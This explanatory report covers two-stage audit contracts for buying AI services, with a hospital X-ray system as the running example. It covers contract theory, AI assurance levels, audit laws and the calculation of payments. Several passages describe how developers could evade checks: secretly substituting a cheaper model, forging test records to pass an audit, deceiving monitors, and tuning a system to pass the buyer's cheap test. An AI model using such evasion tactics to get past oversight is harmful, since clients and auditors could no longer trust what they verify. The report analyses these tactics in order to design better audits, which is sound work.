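# Two-Stage Audit Contracts for AI: Paying for a Costly Safety Audit Only When a Cheap Signal Looks Suspicious

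## The client's problem and the ideas needed to solve it

A two-stage audit contract is an agreement for buying work whose quality the buyer cannot see. The buyer first checks a cheap, imperfect signal of how the supplier did the work, and pays for a thorough audit only if the signal takes certain values. The contract specifies in advance which values trigger an audit and what the supplier receives in each case. Economists have studied such arrangements since about 1980, mainly for loans, insurance claims and employment, and in 2026 computer scientists applied them to buying AI services.

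Suppose a hospital group buys an AI system that sorts incoming X-rays by urgency. The developer has agreed to test the system on images from every type of scanner the hospitals use, and to fix any problems the tests reveal. This work is expensive, and its effects are hard to see in the product because a tested and an untested system may sort X-rays about equally well on an ordinary day. The hospital group could hire outside specialists to examine the system and the developer's testing, but their fee would be a large share of the contract's value. It could also do a cheaper check, such as a short run on a few hundred of its own old images.

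The hospital group is the client. The developer is careful if it did the agreed safety work and careless if it skipped it. Care costs the developer 100, which can be read as thousands of dollars. The first-stage signal is the short run on old images, and a delivery is flagged if it looks suspicious and clean if it does not. The audit is the specialists' examination, which costs the client d and which the system either passes or fails. The figures in this example are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

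| Result | Chance if the developer was careful | Chance if careless | Careless chance divided by careful chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Clean | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Fails the audit | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| Passes the audit | 95% | 20% | 0.21 |

Using two stages reduces what the client spends on audits. A client that audits every delivery from a careful developer spends d each time. If it audits only the one in ten that are flagged, it spends 0.1d per delivery on average. Whether the developer will still be careful with fewer audits depends on the payments.

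### Why the form of payment matters

Economists call the developer's choice a hidden action and the resulting incentive problem moral hazard. As Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) put it in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, the client enjoys the benefit of care while the developer bears its cost. A bad result doesn't prove that the developer was careless, because a careful developer can be unlucky. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, describe the same difficulty for clients who pay for a good model and may be getting a cheaper one. In their benchmark data, an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded 61% of the time and the smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, while Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run. A provider that secretly replaced Opus with Sonnet would save 70% of its running costs, and a client who saw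 only a handful of tasks probably wouldn't notice.

A flat fee gives the developer no financial reason to be careful. If the hospital group pays 300 whatever happens, a careful developer keeps 200 and a careless one keeps 300. Professional pride or fear for its reputation may still keep the developer from being careless.

The usual remedy is payment by results. The client cannot base payment on a choice it does not see, so it bases payment on observable results, for example by paying a bonus only for a clean first-stage signal. In contract theory, a contract is a rule that assigns a payment to each observable result.

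A client paying for safety by results would most naturally pay for the absence of harm, but such a payment can be too small to make the supplier take precautions. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study a supplier that can skip a costly safety step. Let k be the cost of the step and α the probability that skipping it leads to harm, and suppose the supplier receives nothing if harm occurs. Skipping the step saves the supplier k but loses it its pay with probability α, so it takes the step only if α times its expected pay is at least k. If its pay is a share of R, the value the client gets, then even the whole of R is too little when αR is below k, and no share will make the supplier take the step.

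If care costs 100 and the system is worth 2,000 to the hospital group, such a payment rule can secure care only if skipping the safety work causes visible harm in at least 5% of deliveries. Fallah and Jordan prove the result for payments proportional to value. In their model, the same arithmetic applies to any other payment scheme unless the client is willing to pay more on average than the system is worth. Basing payment on outcomes therefore gives the developer the weakest incentive to prevent rare and serious harms, which a hospital has most reason to fear. This is a strong argument for basing payment on evidence about the safety work itself, which an audit supplies.

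Contract theorists usually assume limited liability, which means that payments to the developer cannot be negative. This rules out using a huge fine to fix the problem. A developer whose system overlooks a collapsed lung may lose its fee but does not pay the hospital's damages. Although this is a simplification, since real contracts sometimes contain penalties, it is a sensible starting point for a small firm with few assets.

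Limited liability can make the client pay more than the work costs. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which an agent can make no effort, a middling effort that costs it 1, or a full effort that costs it 2. Full effort produces the best outcome five times in six, and middling effort produces it half the time. To secure full effort, the client must pay 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise, because the agent would do better with middling effort if the payment were any smaller. The average payment is then 2.5, and the agent keeps 0.5 more than its effort costs because the client cannot fine it for a poor outcome.

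How much extra the client pays depends on how well the evidence separates care from carelessness. The likelihood ratio, in the last column of the table, measures this. It is how many times more probable a result is from a careless developer than from a careful one. A flag has a ratio of 5 and a failed audit a ratio of 16, so a failed audit is much stronger evidence of carelessness. When the developer has only two choices and both sides care only about average amounts, the cheapest contract pays only for the result that is the strongest evidence of care.

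The probability that a flagged delivery comes from a careless developer depends on how common carelessness is, as well as on the flag's likelihood ratio. If one developer in twenty is careless and the ratio is 5, only about one flagged delivery in five comes from a careless developer. The ratios for the flag and the audit can be multiplied when the audit result depends on the developer's care and not on the flag, as the running example assumes. A delivery that is flagged and then passes the audit has a combined ratio of 5 × 0.21, or about 1.05, so the client knows little more about the developer's care than it did at the start.

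### The order of events

The contract works through the following sequence.

1. The client offers an adaptive contract, which states which first-stage signals lead to an audit and what the client will pay after each signal and audit result.
2. The developer accepts and decides, unseen, whether to be careful.
3. The developer delivers the system, and the client sees whether it is flagged or clean.
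4. The client follows the contract and either skips the audit or buys it for d.
5. If there is an audit, the auditor reports a pass or a fail.
6. The client pays the amount that the contract attaches to what it has seen.

*Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* (Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné, 2002) expresses the same scheme in symbols. The client always observes a routine signal X. It then either pays w(X) at once, or spends K on an audit, learns a second signal Y and pays s(X, Y). It audits with probability m(X). In the running example both signals have two values, so the contract consists of two audit probabilities and six payments.

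The developer makes its choice at step 2, when it has only the client's promise to rely on. By step 4 the audit can no longer influence that choice, so the client may be tempted to skip the audit and save d. Commitment is the client's ability to bind itself to auditing as announced despite this temptation. If a hospital group repeatedly waives the audit, developers will soon expect it to do so.

### Deterring shortcuts and catching faults

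An audit can deter the developer from cutting corners, and it can catch a faulty system before the system harms anyone. A client should know which of these purposes it is paying for.

Insurance companies have a similar pair of aims. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) models an insurer that checks each claim for signs of fraud and sends the suspicious ones to a special investigation unit. The investigations detect false claims, and the prospect of them discourages people from filing such claims. Because of this deterrence, the insurer should investigate some claims even when the investigation costs more than it can expect to recover. If it considered only the return on each investigation, it would investigate too few claims and face more fraud.

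If the contract in the running example succeeds in deterring carelessness, every flagged developer has been careful. One audit in twenty still fails, and each failure penalizes a developer who did the work. Each audit looks wasteful on its own, but developers would not take the same care without the prospect of being audited.

Catching faults is different from checking whether the developer did its work, because a careful developer can deliver a dangerous system. It may run every agreed test and still miss a fault that appears with one rare scanner. An audit that finds this fault protects patients, whether or not the fault is evidence of careless work. Conversely, specialists who inspect the developer's test records may reliably learn whether it did the work but learn nothing about a fault that the tests missed.

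The two purposes also call for different timing. An audit meant only to deter can take place months after the hospitals start using the system, provided the client still holds back enough of the payment. An audit meant to protect patients must come before the hospitals rely on the system, and a failure must lead to repair or withdrawal. In Fallah and Jordan's model, the inspection comes before any harm, but its result affects only the supplier's pay. Their results are therefore about deterrence, and a client that also wants to catch faults has to value that separately.

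### From bank loans to AI

The idea of checking only some cases began with lending. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked why so many loans promise a fixed repayment when borrowers' earnings vary. In the model, only the borrower sees how much a project has earned, unless the borrower pays for verification. Without verification, the repayment cannot vary with earnings, because the borrower would always report whichever figure required the smallest repayment. The borrower therefore owes a fixed sum, except when earnings are low, in which case the borrower asks for verification and repays less. The reduced repayment and the cost of verification must total less than the fixed sum, or the borrower would not ask.

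Townsend showed that the best contract of this kind requires verification only when earnings fall below some cutoff. This resembles ordinary debt, where outsiders inspect the books only after a default, and insurance with a deductible, where small losses are neither claimed nor investigated. Townsend also found that random verification can do better than a fixed cutoff, and called this a major criticism of the simpler scheme.

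The hospital group's problem differs from the lender's in two ways. First, verification in Townsend's model never errs, whereas the hospital group's audit fails some careful developers and passes some careless ones. Second, the lender wants to know an outcome, while the hospital group wants to know about the developer's effort. *Environmental Auditing in Management Systems and Public Policy* (Sinclair-Desgagné and Gabel, 1996) draws this second distinction, between audits that verify a declared result and audits that provide information about an input such as effort.

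Baiman and Demski (1980) studied the problem of effort in *Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*. In their model, as Li and Yang (2018) summarise it in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, an employer can pay an outside auditor for a further signal. Dye (1986), in *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, and others then worked out when the employer should investigate after poor results and when after good ones.

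Sinclair-Desgagné and Gabel study environmental auditing, perhaps the closest older parallel to AI safety. A manager divides effort between making profits and protecting the environment. The firm monitors profits routinely but audits environmental diligence only some of the time, because it is costly to assess. A developer that divides its staff between new features and safety testing faces much the same problem. The theory recommends linking employees' pay to audit results. Environmental auditing had spread, but surveys that the two economists cite suggested that companies did not explicitly make this link.

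The work on AI keeps this structure but changes the hidden choice. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the provider chooses which model to run, and the client decides after a coarse evaluation whether to buy a finer evaluation. Velasevic and colleagues study subscriptions and show that a contract that would work for a fixed period can fail if the client can cancel at any time. If the provider is paid only if every task succeeds, and the client leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid and has no reason to run the better model.

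Both papers concern the quality of a model's output, which a client can score task by task. But skipped safety work may not show up in any ordinary task, so a high score on everyday X-rays is weak evidence that the work was done. To apply these contracts to safety, a client needs a cheap signal and an audit whose results depend on the safety work itself.

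## What safety audits a client can obtain, and on what terms

In the running example, the audit has a known price and known error rates, but real safety audits of AI systems follow few common standards. A client that wants the option of an audit must decide how deep the audit should go and find someone able to do it. The client must also agree on the terms before signing the contract, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

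### What an audit would examine

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define a thorough audit of a leading AI developer as work by an independent third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditors verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and they evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying a claim means confirming that a specific statement is true. For the hospital group, the auditors would confirm that the developer tested images from every scanner on the agreed list. Evaluation involves measurement or analysis, such as finding out how often the system ranks a collapsed lung as routine.

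This access matters because an outsider who can only use the finished product sees how it behaves, but not how the developer prepared it. Depending on the depth of the audit, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see test logs, incident reports, internal risk assessments, records of decisions and versions of the system with the safeguards removed. They also want auditors to interview staff. An auditor of the X-ray system would ask for the test results for each scanner, a list of the faults they revealed and a record of who approved the release.

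Developers have good reasons to guard this material, which may include trade secrets, so auditors can work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements. But auditors should run their tests where the developer cannot watch, because a developer that learns what the tests are can prepare its system for them.

An audit can also be accurate about something other than the system the client uses. A developer usually keeps many versions of a system, and the auditor may examine the one that behaves best. Settings may change after the audit, and components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors and propose auditing the company as a whole. A client buying one product usually can't arrange that, but it can insist that the auditor examine the version it received, with the settings its staff use.

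The proposal covers companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It excludes companies that only build products on other firms' models, and the hospital group's developer may well be one of these. If so, Brundage and colleagues would consider an audit of the developer fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. The hospital group has no contract with that model's maker, so it can't send in an auditor and can only ask its developer to choose a model that has passed an audit.

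### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and roughly estimate what each might cost.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; tests through the developer's software interface and some internal documents about one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
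| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; partial access to the system's internals, samples of test logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
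| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

For a two-stage contract, the most important difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because the client wants to know whether the developer did the agreed safety work. An AAL-1 auditor takes the developer's statements largely at face value, so a careless developer with tidy paperwork may pass. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests and asks staff how they made decisions in practice, and is therefore likely to discover skipped work.

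Suppose a lighter audit passed 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones. A careless developer would then be only four times as likely to fail as a careful one. A flag in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 5, so the client would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for weaker evidence than the cheap signal had already provided. The assurance levels describe what an audit can detect but don't include error rates. A client has to estimate those rates, perhaps by asking an auditor how it would notice each way a developer could skip the work.

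AAL-3 and AAL-4 are a poor fit for a contract that audits only on suspicion. Both depend on several years of monitoring throughout development, which a client cannot start after a delivery looks suspicious. They are also the least ready. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

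That leaves AAL-2 as the natural model for the second stage. It can detect negligence, but it assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor. This is an important weakness, because a developer that skipped the scanner tests and forged the records might pass.

### What assessors have done, and what they charge

Practice up to the end of 2025 fell well short of these plans. Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. They mostly tested what models could do and paid much less attention to how companies managed risk. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without letting the assessors examine them again.

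A few assessments went deeper. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at AAL-1. Outside reviewers examined the safety work behind OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. For some of this work, the institutes had access to models' written reasoning and to internal documents.

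These cases show that a developer can give outsiders access without losing control of its confidential information. They are weaker evidence that a customer could get the same access, because developers and governments arranged the assessments. Developers also substantially influenced the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used non-public information.

There is no public price list for this kind of work, and assessors usually work under individual, confidential contracts, so outsiders cannot see what they charge or how many people they assign. The costs in the table are Brundage and colleagues' estimates for audits of frontier companies, given "with very high uncertainty". An audit of a single X-ray product might cost much less.

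Even these rough figures show why auditing on suspicion is attractive. If the amounts in the running example are in thousands of dollars, d would be about 1,000 for an AAL-2 audit, ten times the developer's cost of care. With a careful developer, auditing only after a flag would cut the client's average audit spending per delivery from 1,000 to 100.

Some costs do not shrink in this way. The client must find an auditor, agree on confidentiality and arrange secure access before it knows whether it will need an audit. If this preparation costs 50, the average cost rises to 150, even though most deliveries are never audited. If the client waits for a flag before preparing, the developer has time to clean up its records while the terms are negotiated.

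Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, which would give auditors definite requirements to check against.

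### What the law already requires

A client needs to know which audits will happen anyway, so that it doesn't pay for them needlessly, but as of December 2026 there are very few.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, follows an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check. SB 53 does not require audits. New York's original RAISE Act required large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance, but legislators dropped this duty from the amended version (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

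The EU AI Act regulates many systems according to their use. Providers of certain high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, keep technical documentation and monitor their products after sale, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A conformity assessment checks that a product meets the legal requirements. For many kinds of high-risk system, the provider may do the assessment itself, but software that counts as a medical device, as an X-ray sorter probably would, usually needs an outside body to do it. The Act's duties begin on different dates for different kinds of system, so a European client has to check which ones already apply to its supplier.

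Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

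The Illinois audit will give clients free, useful information about the makers of the largest models. But it concerns catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons or an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A company could pass without anyone checking whether a product built on its model works on images from an old scanner. The audit is also annual, so it may come many months before or after a particular delivery.

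StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws in September. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law does not require any company to hire one. But if someone sues over harm from the development or use of an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A hospital group that uses an audited system may therefore find it somewhat easier to defend itself in court.

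The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, which must open by 1 January 2029 according to the bill summary on CalMatters. The law bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws. A client signing a long contract should allow for this requirement when it names its auditor. Californian law may change again. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes a proposal, the Assure Act, that would cover more companies and extend the state's rules to model development.

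None of these laws lets a customer send its own auditor to a developer when a delivery looks suspicious. A client that wants this right has to obtain it by contract.

### Writing the right to audit into the contract

Technology contracts often include an audit-rights clause, which lets the customer or its chosen auditor inspect the supplier's records, systems or premises. A routine clause might allow one audit a year after written notice. A "for cause" clause allows an audit when a stated event occurs, such as a security breach, a regulator's inquiry or a poor result in an earlier audit. The "for cause" clause is the closest legal form to a two-stage audit contract, because the stated event serves as the first-stage signal.

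Unlike an adaptive contract, an ordinary "for cause" clause usually gives the customer a right to audit but not a duty, so the developer may expect the customer to skip the audit to save money. It also often lacks the adaptive contract's schedule of payments for each audit result, which leaves the parties to argue about compensation afterwards.

A clause that supplies both for the hospital group might read as follows. The wording is illustrative and does not come from a contract in use.

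> If the system ranks more than 12 of the 300 reference images wrongly, the client shall appoint an auditor from Schedule A within ten working days. The developer shall give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary to determine whether the developer carried out the tests in Schedule B. If the developer does not provide them within twenty working days, the client shall treat the audit as failed. The client shall pay the auditor the same fee whatever the result. Schedule C sets the developer's payment after each result.

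The trigger is a number that both sides can check. A phrase such as "reasonable grounds for concern" would be more flexible, but a careless developer could dispute the grounds and delay the audit. A client may also want other triggers, such as an unannounced change of the underlying model or a serious incident at another customer's site. A client that wants incidents to trigger an audit should require the developer to notify it directly, because it might not otherwise hear about them. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

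The access wording borrows from the same bill, which entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work. In return, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. A client could offer these protections too, since they address the developer's most legitimate objection without hindering the audit much.

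The contract must treat a refused audit as a failed one. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide would refuse access and take whatever payment the contract attached to an unaudited delivery. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences from an unjustified refusal. The contract should also oblige the developer to keep its test records and a copy of the delivered version, so that they still exist if an audit begins weeks later.

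The fixed fee keeps the auditor's income independent of its findings. The Illinois General Assembly's bill and the Californian text in GovBuddy both prohibit making an auditor's pay depend on the result. Under these rules, the client can still vary what it pays the developer, which is necessary for an adaptive contract.

Contracts sometimes require the developer to reimburse the cost of an audit that uncovers a serious breach, which acts as a penalty on the developer. Under limited liability, the client can recover no more than it has held back from the fee. A client that has already paid 250 of a 300 fee can therefore recover at most 50, whatever the audit cost.

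### Who can obtain an audit

Besides the loss of secrets, developers have legal reasons to resist an audit. Cooley warns them that audit reports may guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. Whether a developer accepts this risk depends partly on how much it wants the client's business.

Governments are in the strongest position to obtain audits because they can make one a condition of bidding for a contract. Brundage and colleagues urge them to do so, especially for health and defence. StateScoop reports that California already requires AI suppliers seeking state contracts to address risks that include bias and harmful content. This requirement is weaker than an inspection of the supplier's work, but it shows that suppliers will accept conditions to sell to a large public buyer.

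A large enterprise can bargain for an audit clause when its contract is a substantial part of the developer's income. The hospital group may therefore get one from a specialist X-ray company but not from the maker of the underlying model, which has many other customers. A small clinic will probably have to accept standard terms from both, but it can still read published audit summaries and ask whether the developer has commissioned its own audit.

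Careful developers can benefit from agreeing to the audit clause. Brundage and colleagues argue that without audits, a less careful company can make the same claims as a responsible one at lower cost. In the running example, a careful developer has a 10% chance of being flagged and then a 5% chance of failing the audit, so it faces the failure payment in 0.5% of deliveries, compared with 40% for a careless developer. The clause costs a careful developer very little, so a flat refusal is a reason for caution. It isn't proof of carelessness, since a careful company may also fear leaks or lawsuits.

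### Sharing the cost

When one client audits a developer, the developer's other customers benefit. If the audit uncovers a fault, the repair reaches everyone who uses the same version. The developer may also do its safety work because it might be audited, and that work usually protects all its customers, since the developer does most of it once for the whole product.

This creates a free-rider problem. Suppose 20 hospital groups use the same system, and an audit costs 1,000 but is worth 80 to each of them. The audit is worth 1,600 to the groups together, but none would buy it alone, and each would prefer that another paid. If they split the bill equally, each would pay 50 for an audit worth 80 to it. Sharing the audit also gives them more leverage, because a developer that fails it may lose part of its payment from all 20.

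The shared audit works much better if the group waits for several flags before starting it. Suppose each client's test wrongly flags a careful developer 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. If any single flag could start the audit, the 20 clients would audit a careful developer 88% of the time. If the rule required at least six flags, they would audit a careful developer about 1% of the time and a careless one about 98% of the time. These figures are the best case, because tests at hospitals with similar scanners will tend to make the same errors.

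Clients can share only some of the audit work. An auditor can examine the developer's test records once for everyone, but a hospital with unusual scanners or its own settings may need a further check. The contracts must also allow clients to exchange results, which a standard confidentiality clause may forbid.

The developer could also commission one audit and show the report to every client. Independent laboratories that test consumer products have long worked this way, and manufacturers pay for certification because buyers avoid products without it. Clients then don't have to organise themselves, but the auditor has a reason to please the company that pays it.

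Insurers could also organise the sharing. An insurer that covers 50 hospitals bears part of the loss at each, so it may find an audit worthwhile when no single hospital does. Some insurers do not cover harm from AI because they cannot judge the risk. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply the missing information. They cite a proposed underwriting standard from the AI Underwriting Company as an example of how insurers could distinguish audited from unaudited models. Lower premiums for audited systems would give even a small clinic a financial reason to choose one. But the insurer has no contract with the developer, so its policyholders would have to secure the right to audit and permission to pass on the report.

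## Computing the contract

The hospital group's draft clause leaves the developer's payments to a Schedule C. To write that schedule, the client must decide which signals should trigger an audit and what to pay after each result, so that the developer chooses to be careful and the client spends as little as possible. Saig and colleagues model this problem and give a procedure for solving it. They designed the method for a provider's choice of AI model, but its only inputs are the developer's options, the cost of each option and how likely each option is to produce each result. The method therefore also applies to skipped safety work, if the client can estimate those numbers.

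### The model

The developer picks one action i from a list. In the running example, the actions are careful and careless. The first-stage signal is k, and the result of any audit is j.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| c(i) | Cost of action i to the developer | 100 if careful, 0 if careless |
| q(i,k) | Chance of signal k after action i | Flagged: 10% if careful, 50% if careless |
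| d(k) | Price of an audit after signal k | d after either signal |
| g(i,k,j) | Chance of audit result j after action i and signal k | Pass: 95% if careful, 20% if careless |
| r(k,j) | Value of the delivery to the client | Depends on the system |
| p(k) | 1 if the client audits after signal k, otherwise 0 | The client chooses |
| s(k) | Payment after signal k without an audit | The client chooses |
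| t(k,j) | Payment after signal k and audit result j | The client chooses |

The client announces p, s and t before the developer acts, and limited liability keeps every payment at zero or above. The developer's expected payment from action i is

T(i) = Σₖ q(i,k) × [(1 − p(k)) s(k) + p(k) Σⱼ g(i,k,j) t(k,j)].

The bracket holds the payment for signal k, or the average payment over the audit results if that signal leads to an audit. The formula weights each bracket by how often its signal appears. The client's expected audit cost is D(i) = Σₖ q(i,k) p(k) d(k), and the delivery's expected value is R(i) = Σₖ q(i,k) Σⱼ g(i,k,j) r(k,j).

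The developer earns T(i) − c(i) on average and picks the action i that maximises this, breaking ties in the client's favour. The client keeps R(i) − T(i) − D(i).

In this model the client receives the value r(k,j) whether or not it audits, so the calculation counts only the audit's deterrent effect. A client that also wants to catch faults can subtract the expected value of catching them from the price of the audit. Since d(k) may differ between signals, the net price can be lower after a flag, when faults are probably more common.

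### The procedure

The audit decisions p and the payments s and t are all unknown, and the formula for T(i) multiplies them together, which makes the full problem awkward to solve directly. Once the client fixes the audit decisions, only the payments are unknown and the problem becomes a linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Ordinary spreadsheet software can solve a small one. The procedure is as follows.

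1. Choose the action to induce, such as being careful.
2. Choose an audit policy, such as "audit clean deliveries only".
3. Draw the possible events as a tree and list its end points. A signal without an audit is an end point, and so is each audit result after a signal that leads to one. Multiply the probabilities along each branch.
4. Find the payments that cost least on average, subject to two conditions. No payment is negative, and the wanted action earns the developer at least as much as any other.
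5. Add the expected audit bill.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every policy and keep the cheapest.

The third step turns a two-stage contract into an ordinary one, in which the client pays for results on a single list. If the client isn't sure that care is worth paying for, it runs the procedure for each action and picks the one that leaves it with the highest payoff.

Under the policy of auditing clean deliveries, the running example has three end points.

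| End point | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10% | 50% | −40 points |
| Clean, then passes | 85.5% | 10% | +75.5 points |
| Clean, then fails | 4.5% | 40% | −35.5 points |

With only two actions, the linear program has a simple solution. The client pays only for the result that is the strongest evidence of care. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) gives the payment as the cost of care divided by the difference between that result's probability with care and without it. Here the result is a clean delivery that passes its audit, so the payment is 100 ÷ 0.755, or about 132. A careful developer earns it 85.5% of the time, so the average payment is 113. The same calculation gives the following costs for all four policies.

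| Policy | Result that earns the payment | Payment | Average payment | Average audit bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never audit | Clean | 250 | 225 | 0 |
| Audit flagged deliveries | Clean | 250 | 225 | 0.1d |
| Audit clean deliveries | Clean, then passes | 132 | 113 | 0.9d |
| Audit every delivery | Clean, then passes | 132 | 113 | d |

Auditing clean deliveries is cheapest when d is below about 124, and never auditing is cheapest above that. Auditing only the suspicious deliveries is never cheapest. Passing an audit after a suspicious signal has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, so it is almost no evidence of care, and the client gains nothing by rewarding it.

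A client might still prefer a more intuitive contract that pays one fee unless the delivery is flagged and then fails the audit. A careful developer would collect that fee 99.5% of the time and a careless one 60%, so the fee must be 100 ÷ (0.995 − 0.60), or about 253. The average cost is then 252 + 0.1d, compared with 225 for the contract that never audits. This contract costs more but makes pay more predictable, because a careful developer almost always gets its fee. That predictability has no value in the model because both sides are assumed to care only about averages.

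### Whether care is worth buying

Suppose care raises the system's average value to the hospital group by 200. Without audits, care costs the client 225, so it does better to accept carelessness. With an audit priced at 50, the total falls to 113 + 45 = 158, and care becomes worth paying for. The developer also gains, making an average profit of 13 on work the client would not otherwise have paid for. If care were worth 300, the client would have paid for it anyway, and audits would cut the developer's profit from 125 to 13. Saig and colleagues describe both effects, so a developer's attitude to an audit clause may depend on whether the client would pay for care without one.

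Audit costs can also use up the entire surplus from a deal. In an example from the same paper, a developer can do nothing, which costs it nothing and gives the client nothing, or do work that costs it 1 and gives the client 2, so full cooperation would create a surplus of 1. The first-stage signal is the same whatever the developer does, while an audit costs 1 and reveals the choice without error. To induce the work, the client must audit every time and pay 1 for a good result, which leaves it with 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Without an audit, the client can't tie payment to the work, so the developer does nothing and the client again gets 0.

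In standard contract models without audits, the client observes the value it receives, so paying the developer a share of that value always leaves the client some benefit. In the example, the client cannot see the value without an audit. This is often true of safety work, because its value lies in accidents that do not happen. An informative first-stage signal could make the deal worthwhile for the client. If the signal flagged careless work 80% of the time and never flagged careful work, the client could pay 1.25 for a clean signal, skip the audit and keep 0.75.

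### Audits that cannot change the payment

Saig and colleagues prove that auditing after a signal is pointless if the contract pays nothing whatever the audit finds. If the client skips that audit and still pays nothing, the developer's average income from each action stays the same, because it earned nothing after that signal anyway. The developer therefore chooses the same action, and the client saves the price of the audit.

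The same argument applies if the client pays the developer the same positive amount after every audit result, since the client could pay that amount without auditing. An audit deters only if its result affects what the developer receives.

Suppose a hospital group withholds the whole fee as soon as a delivery is flagged, then sends in auditors to establish blame. Under limited liability, the developer has nothing left to lose, so the audit adds no deterrence. It can deter only if the contract restores part of the fee after a pass or allows a penalty beyond the fee after a failure. The proof doesn't rule out auditing to find a fault before patients are exposed to it.

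### More than one way to be careless

So far, the developer could only do the safety work or skip it. But a developer that knows the hospital group will test the system on its old X-rays could skip the safety work and tune the system to do well on old X-rays. Suppose tuning costs 20, and the tuned system is flagged 10% of the time, as with careful work, but passes the audit only 20% of the time, as with careless work.

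The contract that pays 250 for a clean delivery now fails, because tuning earns the same payments as care and costs 80 less. No other payment based on the first-stage signal alone would work either. Dütting and colleagues show that a client can induce an action unless some mix of the other actions produces exactly the same probabilities at a lower average cost. The client therefore has to audit something. Solving again with tuning as a possible action gives these costs.

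| Policy | Payments | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never audit | None induce care | – |
| Audit flagged deliveries | 263 if clean; 1,067 if flagged and then passes | 338 + 0.1d |
| Audit clean deliveries | 132 if clean and then passes | 113 + 0.9d |
| Audit every delivery | 132 if clean and then passes | 113 + d |

Auditing on suspicion is now the cheapest policy once d exceeds about 281. At a price of 1,000, it costs the client 438 on average, while auditing the clean deliveries costs 1,013. The developer's ability to game the cheap signal therefore gives the client a good reason to audit flagged deliveries when audits are expensive.

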